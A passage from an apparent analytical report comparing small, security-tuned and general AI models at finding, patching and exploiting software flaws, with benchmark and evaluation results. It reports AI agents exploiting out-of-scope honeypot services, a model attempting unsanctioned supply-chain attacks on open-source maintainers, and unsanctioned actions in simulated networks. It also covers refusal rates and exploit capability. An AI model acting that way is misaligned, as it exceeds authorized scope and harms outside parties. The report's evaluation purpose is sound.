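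Fort's *System Over Model* describes nano-analyzer, a scanner Fort built in reply. The program is about 1,700 lines long and looks at every file in a codebase. For each file, a cheap model writes a briefing on where outside data enters and which memory areas have a fixed size. The model then uses the briefing and some worked examples to look for flaws. Finally, it reviews each finding over several rounds, in which it can search the rest of the code.

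In this scaffold, GPT-OSS-20b reported the FreeBSD flaw in two of three runs on the whole file and in none of three on the patched file. Given only the patched function, it had failed all three runs. GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three runs, compared with two of eight in Semgrep's test. The scaffold probably explains much of that gap, although the scoring also differed, since Semgrep counted only a model's top finding and Fort counted any finding that survived triage.

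Fort then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of findings survived triage. He and some coding assistants reviewed the top 30 to 40, and a number were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug in the file server's security code, and the project's security team began investigating a memory error about 26 years old. The scan answers the objection that small models can find flaws only when someone shows them where to look, but it doesn't show that they find as much as a stronger model would. Fort expects the scanner to miss most of the 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AISLE found those with a range of models, including Anthropic's, so its record doesn't show what small models can do on their own.

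An outside test shows how much checking remains after triage. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, a security trainer who sells a course on such tools, ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight general models. With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner marked 30 findings valid. One was a real defect, but not the flaw Mythos had found. GPT-OSS-20b detected that flaw, but the triage vote rejected it. Both misses were partly bad luck, since Gemma found the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of the file and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived 11 of 14 repeat triages.

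Repetition did not get rid of the false alarms, so clearbluejar added a step in which the same model traces each finding back to a point where an attacker could enter. This cut Gemma's findings from 30 to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to 4, and kept the known flaw in all five trials. A person still had to check the remaining findings.

AISLE sells a system, so it has an obvious interest in arguing that the system matters more than the model. But the evidence on false alarms is incomplete for the largest models too. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that Anthropic didn't publish how often Mythos wrongly flagged sound code.

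### Patching

General models do most of the patching in current systems, while the best small specialists, such as VulnLLM-R, only detect flaws. Patches are hard to evaluate because a patch can stop a crash without fixing the underlying flaw.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an incomplete fix to mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a program passes 15 or more values to a function, mruby's compiler is supposed to pack them into a list. In one case it miscounted the values and didn't pack them. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated an ordinary value as the address of a list and read memory it shouldn't have. An AI agent added a check, at the place where the crash happened, that the value was a list. This stopped the original crash, but the compiler still miscounted. A similar command still caused a crash, and if the first value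 happened to be a list, the program carried on with the wrong data.

Shen and colleagues collected 213 C and C++ flaws whose correct fix lies outside the chain of functions in the crash report. They moved the flaws into newer versions of the software and altered the surrounding code, because on an older test about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' published ones. Each patch had to block the original proof of concept and many variations on it, and the program had to handle harmless inputs correctly.

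The best three agents passed the original proof of concept over 97% of the time. Their pass rate fell to 75–82% with the variations and to roughly half with the harmless inputs. A proof of concept is therefore a good check that a flaw exists but a much weaker check that a patch removes it. OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, solved 59.2% of the tasks, while Atlantis, the purpose-built system that won the US government's 2025 competition for this kind of work, solved 48.4%. On 67 of the tasks, all 11 agents failed.

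### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran that competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. Seven finalist teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in real open-source software without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, averaging 45 minutes per patch. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted (25 by a later count).

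Much of the searching didn't need a language model. A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes, so every flaw it reports comes with an input that triggers it. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later ran ordinary fuzzers on the competition's software and found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The fuzzers found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs must often follow strict formats. Language models could work out those formats from the code, and six of the teams each found 7 to 16 flaws that fuzzing alone had missed.

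The winning system, built by Team Atlanta, did contain a small trained model. The team's *Teaching LLMs to Retrieve* describes training a three-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to choose which pieces of code a larger model should see before writing a patch. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, put the model's size at seven billion parameters in *AIxCC finals* (2025) and believed that only Team Atlanta had trained its own model. The idea came from an earlier round, when only 5 of 20 patches for one flaw compiled into a working program. After the team added two missing definitions by hand, 18 of 20 did.

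Team Atlanta used reinforcement learning on seven flaws to teach a small model to find such definitions itself. The model read a crash report and requested pieces of code over four rounds. GPT-4.1, a general model, then wrote a patch, and the reward depended largely on whether the patch worked. In the team's tests, the two models together produced sound patches for 9 to 11 of 18 flaws, depending on the stage of training. The team gives no comparable figure for Llama without this training. In the final, the two models patched a memory flaw in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic.

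The small model was a minor part of the winning system, however. The winners' technical report, *ATLANTIS* (2025), lists six patching agents that the team built itself. Only one uses the small model, and the others rely on general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Zhang and colleagues found that about 94% of all teams' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody has rerun the competition without the small model, so its effect on the score is unknown.

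Reliability seems to have mattered more than the choice of model. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points and Trail of Bits 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability, though several of them work at Georgia Tech, which supplied part of the winning team. The second- and third-placed systems stopped scoring partway through, probably because Wireshark's test files needed about a terabyte of disk space. Trail of Bits came second even though it had deliberately avoided the most expensive reasoning models.

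The competition also supports checking patches carefully. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to Claude Code and found that 38% of the patches that passed every automatic test were still wrong. The share of wrong patches was 16–21% for the competition's two highest-scoring systems, which tried each patch against several crashing inputs or had a model review failed attempts.

### Cost, speed and private use

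Small models are far cheaper per token. In Fort's price list from April 2026, a million tokens of input cost $0.03 with GPT-OSS-20b, $2.50 with GPT-5.4 and $5 with Claude Opus 4.6. FreeBSD's kernel has about 7.5 million lines. If a line averages ten tokens, reading it all once costs roughly $2, $190 or $375, plus the cost of the model's answers and triage. Even the highest price is affordable for an operating system, but the difference matters more to someone who wants to scan every new version of thousands of programs. Fort's scans of two kernels and all his tests that weekend cost under $100.

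DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending in the competition's final at $359,000, of which $82,000 went to language models. Most of the rest paid for ordinary computing, such as building the software and running fuzzers. Free models would therefore have reduced the total by less than a quarter.

Training can also make a model quicker by teaching it to reason briefly. Dahiya and colleagues report that SuperIntel's defense model used 218 tokens per function, compared with 572 for Codex 5.3 and 3,961 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It took 2.3 seconds on average, while Codex took 22 and the Claude models about a minute. GPT-5.4, without reasoning, took only 1.2 seconds but was among the least accurate. The times for the general models include waiting for the provider's servers. The difference in speed matters to a programmer waiting for a change to be checked, but it hardly matters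 for a large overnight scan, because providers can process many functions at once.

The strongest advantage of small models may be that they can run on the user's own hardware. SuperIntel's model runs on one high-end data-center GPU, and clearbluejar used models that fit on a single consumer GPU. AISLE sells Snapshot, a product for regulated companies to run on their own premises. According to The Next Web, AISLE claims a false positive rate under 5% and about ten times the cost efficiency of Mythos. That rate would be excellent if it means the share of Snapshot's reports that are wrong. If it instead means the share of sound functions that Snapshot flags, a rate of 5% would still produce about 5,000 false alarms in the 100,000-function example.

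None of this requires a specialized security model. GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma are general models, and a bank can run them on its own systems just as it could run Foundation-Sec-8B. For privacy, the bank needs a model it can download and afford to run. Security training is worthwhile only if it leads to fewer false alarms or shorter reasoning than a general model of the same size produces in the same scaffold.

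## Security-tuned frontier models against the models they came from

OpenAI's Cyber models allow the before-and-after comparison that SuperIntel's test lacked. Each is a tuned variant of a general model that OpenAI also offers, and OpenAI has run many of the same tests on both members of a pair. The pairs are:

- GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI previewed the variant in spring 2026 and announced the full version that June in OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026).
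- GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which came out in August.
- GPT-6 Astra, from September, and GPT-6 Cyber, from November.

Comparing a tuned model with its original still doesn't isolate the effect of tuning on skill, because tuning also changes how often the model agrees to a request. A low score on an attack test can reflect refusals or weaker skill. OpenAI also sells these models and ran most of the tests itself.

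### Willingness

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how much tuning reduces refusals on a set of advanced requests that OpenAI collected, such as bypassing a login, gaining higher privileges on a machine, or combining several flaws into one attack.

| Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguard filter | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the filter | 2.0% |
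| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing Sol's safeguard filter made almost no difference to these refusals, so nearly all of them came from the model's own training. OpenAI had to train the model further to reduce them, which is a good reason to make a tuned variant even if it gains no skill.

OpenAI built the test from especially sensitive requests, so the numbers don't mean that Sol refuses 98% of defenders' work. OpenAI recommends Sol without the filter to most defenders for jobs such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and checking patches. The variant is for people who need exploits or who attack live systems with the owner's permission.

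One sample request is for a complete program that decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies on a Mac without triggering the usual permission prompts. A hired tester might use this program to show a company what a thief could take, and a thief could use it to steal the cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of Sol refused. The test counts how often a model responds, so a high score doesn't show that the code works.

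### Skill

The first GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing fewer requests. OpenAI presented it as more permissive but no more capable, according to Tokenfeed's *OpenAI gives security researchers a model that actually hacks*. The standard GPT-5.5 refused to write working exploits for known vulnerabilities. GPT-5.5 with relaxed restrictions wrote them, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also ran the attack against a test server.

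The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber scored higher than GPT-5.5 on three benchmarks. On CyberGym, which tests the ability to produce proofs of concept for known flaws, it scored 85.6% against 81.8%, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster*. The gap was much wider on ExploitGym, which tests an agent's ability to turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits, at 39.5% against 25.95%. The Executive Brief's *OpenAI upgrades GPT-5.5-Cyber, boosts exploit success, and launches Patch the Planet* also reports 69.8% against 63.1% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of long searches for flaws.

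Refusals could explain some of the difference in scores. If the two models were equally skilled and GPT-5.5-Cyber attempted every task, GPT-5.5 would get its lower scores by refusing about a third of the ExploitGym tasks and about 4% of the CyberGym tasks. A model would plausibly refuse to write exploits more often than proofs of concept, so the larger gap on ExploitGym doesn't necessarily mean that tuning taught exploit writing especially well.

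With GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI explicitly trained for skill as well, and the results were mixed:

- The variant beat Sol on ExploitGym.
- It also beat Sol at finding zero-days in current open-source software and judging how severe they were. OpenAI asked for a proof of concept with the greatest possible impact and a written explanation, and graded both.
- It did worse than Sol on a test that gives points for finding serious flaws, proving them and writing a good report. OpenAI thinks the cause is that the variant sometimes writes shorter, less detailed reports.
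- It did worse on ExploitBench, where an agent must develop a flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages, into a full exploit. ExploitBench leaves more of the software's protections on than ExploitGym does and tells the agent less about the flaw.

OpenAI normally limits agents on ExploitBench to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of acting and seeing the result. Sol did best under that limit and used fewer tokens. The gap narrowed with 600 turns, so the variant may have trailed partly because it works more slowly. It also tends to reason at greater length than Sol, which could explain some of its wins on the other tests. A defender who pays by the token would want to know how the two compare on equal budgets.

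Sol without its filter answered only 2.0% of the advanced requests, but it did better than the variant on ExploitBench, a long exploit-writing task. The completion rate is therefore a poor measure of skill. Sol presumably refuses such work much less often in an isolated test environment, which also makes refusals a weaker explanation for the variant's lead on ExploitGym.

OpenAI's researchers have also used GPT-5.6-Cyber on real software. It found two previously unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could combine. In one, V8's compiler skipped a safety check when converting a value to a whole number, so the number could come out far too large. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, V8 might read or overwrite memory outside the list. The other flaw let an attacker get past the barrier meant to contain such damage. The model also found more than 400 flaws in an operating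 system's kernel that could give an attacker higher privileges. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps, an early customer, wrote that it took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort. These results are useful to defenders, but they don't show how much the tuning contributed, because nobody has reported running Sol on the same jobs.

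GPT-6 Cyber has a clearer lead over its general base model, GPT-6 Astra. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Astra scored 42.4% at its launch, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. On a new test of finding flaws in web applications without seeing their source code, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% and Astra found 32.0%, according to *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. All of these scores come from OpenAI's own tests.

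### Why older ExploitGym scores don't compare

GPT-5.6-Cyber scored higher than GPT-5.5-Cyber when OpenAI ran both on a new implementation of ExploitGym, which it adopted for its August results and which has stricter isolation and monitoring. GPT-5.6-Cyber's score of 32.1% is not directly comparable with the 39.5% that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored in June, before the change.

If 32.1% is the score from that comparison, GPT-5.5-Cyber must have scored below 32.1% in the new implementation, at least seven points lower than in June. A change in the test setup can therefore move a score by more than the 6.1 points between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra. Those two scores are probably comparable because both date from after the change, in November and September, although OpenAI may have adjusted the test again in between.

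### Tuning against a new general model

ExploitGym also gives the most direct comparison between tuning a model and replacing it with a newer one. Sol scored below its tuned variant's 32.1% in August, and Astra scored 42.4%. Replacing Sol with Astra therefore raised the score by more than ten points, while tuning Astra added about six.

Astra, which had no security tuning of this kind, also beat GPT-5.6-Cyber. So for the two months before GPT-6 Cyber came out, OpenAI's best released model for writing exploits, by this test, was a general one. But at launch OpenAI blocked Astra from creating exploits, so a vetted defender who needed an exploit had to use the older, weaker GPT-5.6-Cyber.

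Tuning Sol lowered its ExploitBench result under the standard limit. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra got a perfect score on the public version, so that version can't measure whether tuning improves Astra.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive skill, worked with OpenAI to compare the two general models. Its FrontierCyber test gives a model a goal on current, off-the-shelf software or hardware, with no planted flaw or prepared route to the goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and Astra solved 86.

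| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. Irregular's predictions of difficulty may have been imprecise, or something else, such as refusals, may have held Sol back. If refusals did, Astra's large gain on the easy challenges could partly reflect greater willingness as well as greater skill. But Astra also found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed. One was in the latest release of a widely used open-source database, and Astra used it to take over the server process. Another was in a browser, though Irregular had turned off a protective barrier that an attacker would normally also need to break.

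In Irregular's other tests, the new generation helped most in attacks with many stages, where the agent has to plan and recover from mistakes. Average success on these rose from 27% to 59%. On small, well-defined tasks, Sol already scored 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, and Astra scored 100% on both. Their scores for avoiding detection were nearly equal, at 51% and 52%. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

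Percentage points are a poor way to compare gains from such different starting scores. The table below converts each score to odds (successes per failure) and gives the factor by which the odds rose.

| Step | Test | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning GPT-5.5 | CyberGym | 81.8% | 85.6% | 1.3 |
| Tuning GPT-5.5 | SEC-bench Pro | 63.1% | 69.8% | 1.4 |
| Tuning GPT-5.5 | ExploitGym, old implementation | 25.95% | 39.5% | 1.9 |
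| Tuning GPT-6 Astra | ExploitGym, new implementation | 42.4% | 48.5% | 1.3 |
| Tuning GPT-6 Astra | Web flaws without source code | 32.0% | 40.3% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber | ExploitGym, new implementation | 32.1% | 48.5% | 2.0 |
| Sol to Astra | FrontierCyber | 15% | 38% | 3.5 |
| Sol to Astra | Attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% | 3.9 |

Tuning multiplied the odds by 1.3 to 1.9, while a new model generation multiplied them by 2.0 to 3.9. The comparison is rough because most rows use different tests. It also omits GPT-5.6-Cyber's gains and losses against Sol, for which the text of OpenAI's announcement gives no figures. Including the losses would make tuning look weaker.

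A new model generation doesn't always bring such a big gain. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe flaws Sol found in the tests, and that Sol cost about the same or slightly more per success. Between those two models, tuning may have helped about as much as waiting for the next release.

OpenAI's most striking result for GPT-6 Cyber reflects both security tuning and a newer base model. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, nearly six times the 166 exploits that Sol, the previous generation's untuned model, wrote in the same scaffold. If tuning raised the total by the same proportion as the ExploitGym score, Astra without tuning would have written about 830, but that is only a guess from a different test. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 unknown,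 high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. That is impressive because earlier AI models had already searched Firefox, but Astra might have found many of these flaws too.

OpenAI gave each security-tuned model the same cyber capability rating as the general model it came from. It rated both Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber "High", the level below "Critical", and both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber "Critical". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that a model rated "Critical" can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

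### Zero Energy

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into whole networks, using simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. OpenAI reports that Sol completed all 32 of its steps in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10, although with so few attempts some of the difference could be luck.

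AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which it built with SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders left no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

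| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

(An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).) The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. When every attempt succeeds, a break-in costs the same as an attempt, so a break-in on this network typically cost a few hundred dollars at most.

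A real attack would probably be harder. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so someone using the public version would not get the same results. No security team was watching the network or trying to stop the intruder. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that an error in the setup also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The error makes 12 successes out of 12 less impressive, but it matters less for the comparison with Sol if Sol had the same advantage and still failed.

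All three models are general ones, so OpenAI's models went from failing every run to completing all of them without a Cyber variant. A further general release cut the median time by almost two-thirds. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two weeks after GPT-6 Cyber, so the newest Cyber variant's base model was already out of date. To know whether GPT-6 Cyber was still stronger, a defender would need GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on the same tests with its safeguards off.

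### Staying within authorized targets

A model that writes exploits can also use them on the wrong system. Security testers agree with a client on a *scope*, the list of systems they may attack, and an agent that goes outside it may damage a stranger's computers or break the law. OpenAI made staying in scope a goal of tuning GPT-6 Cyber, alongside skill (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*).

To measure whether agents stay within scope, OpenAI added a honeypot, an exploitable service outside the agent's scope, to ExploitGym. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting out-of-scope services in 99.93% of cases and its predecessor in 94.49%, 凤凰网 reports. That is about one violation in 1,400 cases for GPT-6 Cyber and one in 18 for its predecessor. With safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber had no violations.

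The difference would matter to anyone running many jobs. If each of 100 jobs carried the same risk of a violation as the honeypot test, the chance of at least one violation would be over 99% with the older variant and about 7% with the newer one. Both figures are likely too high, since real jobs probably prompt fewer violations than a test designed to prompt them.

The improvement may also be partly specific to this test. After its models attacked systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI designed a honeypot and used it in training GPT-6 Cyber. A model trained on one honeypot should do well on a similar one, but might still go wrong in a situation that looks different.

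Astra reportedly had a violation rate of zero. If it was tested on the same cases with the same instructions, tuning didn't lower the rate and may have raised it very slightly. But it isn't clear that the tests matched, and a single violation in about 1,400 cases would produce GPT-6 Cyber's 0.07%. The big improvement over GPT-5.6-Cyber could therefore come largely from the new base model, as most of the improvement in skill seems to.

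In September, however, AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software to reach the people who rely on it. Gooding describes attempts of this kind against people who maintain open-source software. OpenAI had found in its own evaluations that Astra was better than Sol at staying in scope, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. These results are compatible with AISI's, because a model can ignore an exposed service in one setting and still attack a software supplier in another.

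Clear instructions may matter as much as the choice of model. In one AISI test, Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into a simulated network. It had permission to attack only the simulation, but nobody had told it explicitly how it could use its open internet connection. OpenAI cites this omission as a possible contributing cause.

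## Whether defensive skill can be separated from offensive skill

The strategy's third claim is that developers can build defensive skill without building offensive skill. This could fail if training a model for defense also makes it better at attack, or if removing its offensive skill also removes some of its defensive skill.

### Where Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview, the model that wrote the FreeBSD exploit, to have such abilities. They attribute these abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements made the model much better at patching.

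This is the developer's own account, and the post describes no experiment to test it, such as training a copy of the model on less code. Any large collection of web text contains much security material, so a model that was "not explicitly trained" may still have learned about security. But other general models fit the account. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes the model as not specifically trained for cyber tasks, yet its cyber abilities exceed those of Opus 4.8, the model it replaced. GPT-6 Astra also had no security tuning, and it beat an older tuned variant at writing exploits.

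If Anthropic is right, leaving attacks out of training isn't enough to keep a model from learning to attack. A model that becomes much better at programming will probably become better at exploits too.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them improve at different times

Skill at finding flaws and skill at exploiting them can have the same cause and still develop at different times. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws and nearly useless at exploiting them. Anthropic sent the makers of Firefox 112 bugs that the model had found, and all of them were real. But when Opus 4.6 tried to turn Firefox flaws into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

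*Section 3*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that in the Firefox test the model received 50 groups of crashes and had five attempts at each, so it didn't have to find the flaws itself. Nearly every successful run used the same two bugs. With those two removed, Mythos Preview still got at least partway to an exploit in 85.2% of attempts, but it ran its own code in only 4.4%, down from 72.4%. The 72.4% figure therefore overstates how reliably it could exploit an arbitrary Firefox flaw.

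Another Anthropic test measures both finding flaws and using them to take over a program. Models get one run at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, and Anthropic grades the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes on the two lowest steps, and Mythos Preview produced 595, a little more than twice as many. At the top step, where the attacker controls what the program does next, Opus 4.6 produced none and Mythos Preview produced ten.

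*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reaches a similar view from public evidence. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests, most of them about exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. The evidence on discovery was harder to interpret. Across 21 organizations, records of serious vulnerabilities rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered defenders up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

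The best models already scored near the maximum on every public discovery test Epoch AI had, so the tests could have missed a large gain in discovery. Its evidence shows that the two skills don't have to improve together, but not that a developer can choose one and leave out the other.

Offensive skill can also help defenders. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it is very good at writing exploits, which lets it check whether a suspected flaw is real. Removing that skill might leave defenders with more false alarms to investigate.

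Anthropic was most worried about a late stage of an attack, which *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes as turning flaws into building blocks and combining them into a complete attack. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a bigger improvement in attacks with many steps than in self-contained challenges, where progress was steadier.

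The gap between finding flaws and exploiting them reappeared with Opus 5. Anthropic reports that the model got better at identifying flaws but remained substantially behind Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at exploiting them. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that on two exploit tests it stayed close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours but fell behind when both had six. So it seems to fall short mostly in its ability to keep making progress on long tasks.

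A defender can therefore choose a model from a stage of general AI progress when models find far more flaws than they can exploit. This doesn't require anyone to separate the two skills. But the gap doesn't last. Only a month before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

### Attack and repair on the same flaws

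Several benchmarks score offense and defense side by side. In 2025, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, collected 40 flaws in 25 real systems, all of which had earned their finders a reward. Agents had to find a flaw, exploit one they had been told about, or patch one they had been told about. The best agent found flaws in only 12.5% of the detection tasks. The other two tasks went better:

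| Agent | Exploited | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex with o3 | 47.5% | 90% |
| OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Five models in the researchers' own scaffold | 37.5–67.5% | 35–60% |

Some of the same models appear in both the first three agents, which look defensive, and the rest, which look balanced. In the researchers' scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning exploited 67.5% of the flaws and patched at most 60%. In Claude Code, which Anthropic designed for editing software, it exploited fewer flaws and patched many more. The models are long out of date, but the result suggests that the balance between offense and defense depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

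Training can't separate defensive skill from offensive skill for one flaw in the collection, because any model that recognizes the flaw can also exploit it. Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let any logged-in user delete another customer's project because the code never checked who owned it. The patch added one condition to a database command, and an attacker only had to log in and request the deletion. FreeBSD's overflow, by contrast, took real skill to exploit even after someone understood it.

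*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) is a newer comparison that covers more vulnerabilities. It tested three general models on the same 209 publicly known memory errors, with the same crash reports for the offensive and defensive tasks.

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
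| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

GPT-5.3-Codex, the older of the two OpenAI models, made 40 fewer successful attacks than GPT-5.5 but only three fewer repairs. That is close to the strategy's goal of a model with much less attack skill and almost as much repair skill, although the difference came from the model's age rather than deliberate design. An "attack" in this test only had to reproduce the recorded misbehavior, which makes it closer to a proof of concept than to a working exploit. The repairs had to build and stop that misbehavior, which incomplete patches often do.

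The balance between attack and repair also varied by type of flaw. Opus 4.7 successfully attacked all 20 use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, and repaired 11 of them. An attacker needs only one path to that memory, while a repair has to deal with every path.

Heldt and colleagues also tested seven systems on five targets whose flaws had no public write-up or fix. Skill at attack was a poor predictor of skill at repair. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max averaged 0.53 out of 1 for attack and zero for repair, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 0.04 for attack and 0.22 for repair. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had the best repair score (0.32) and nearly the best attack score (0.59). Small differences are not meaningful because each system had at most ten comparisons and the two tasks had different marking rules. Refusals may also have lowered some attack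 scores.

Another experiment suggests why defenders might want attack skill themselves. In it, an attacking agent could read each new patch and try to get around it. The defending agent changed the code in 117 rounds and won two of them. Heldt and colleagues also count a patch that breaks the program as a loss, so the attacker didn't necessarily get around the other 115. In separate tests, another exploit still worked in 92 of the 524 cases where a change had stopped the original one. A defender who can't attack the repaired program has no good way to notice that it is still vulnerable.

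*CWE-bench* (2026) comes closer to the defender's real job because its 250 tasks require an agent to find and repair flaws without being given a diagnosis. None of the eleven agents tested was best across all programming languages and types of flaw. Like the other benchmarks, it compares finished models, so it can show that the balance of skills varies but not whether defensive training also improves offensive skill.

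### Whether training carries over

A direct test would train copies of one general model only on detection and patching, then measure how well they write exploits once refusals are removed. It would also train another copy for the same amount on ordinary programming, to show how much of any gain came from programming practice in general. Nobody appears to have published such a study. SuperIntel trained an attack model and a defense model from the same open-weight original, so it already has much of what the study would need.

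The nearest evidence concerns transfer within attack or within defense, and there it is weak:

- *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) describes fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter general model, Qwen3-8B, to write exploits. Its score rose from 6.58 to 9.38 on flaws that let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. It didn't improve on flaws that let a user reach files outside a permitted folder.
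- *From Lab to Reality* (2025) reports that detectors trained on one collection of vulnerable code usually did much worse on others. On a set of recent flaws, trained detectors scored between 3 and 9 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed flaws and false alarms. These were mostly older and simpler than today's language models.
- OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber gained on one exploit test and lost on another.

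If practice with one kind of exploit doesn't help with another, then practice at spotting flaws may do little for exploit writing. That is mildly reassuring about small models fine-tuned for a narrow job. It is less reassuring about a model rewarded for producing crashes, as Xiaomi's was, because producing a crash is part of building many exploits. The argument also doesn't apply to broad training that makes a model better at reasoning about programs, which Anthropic says is the source of Mythos Preview's skill.

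### When an attacker gets the defender's work

A model that can't carry out an attack can still help an attacker, who can pass its output to something that can. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CyberDualEval* as part of a benchmark of 430 vulnerable programs. They rated each proof of concept on a four-level scale, because some are far closer to an attack than others.

| Level | What the proof of concept provides | Example | Who could turn it into an attack |
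|---|---|---|---|
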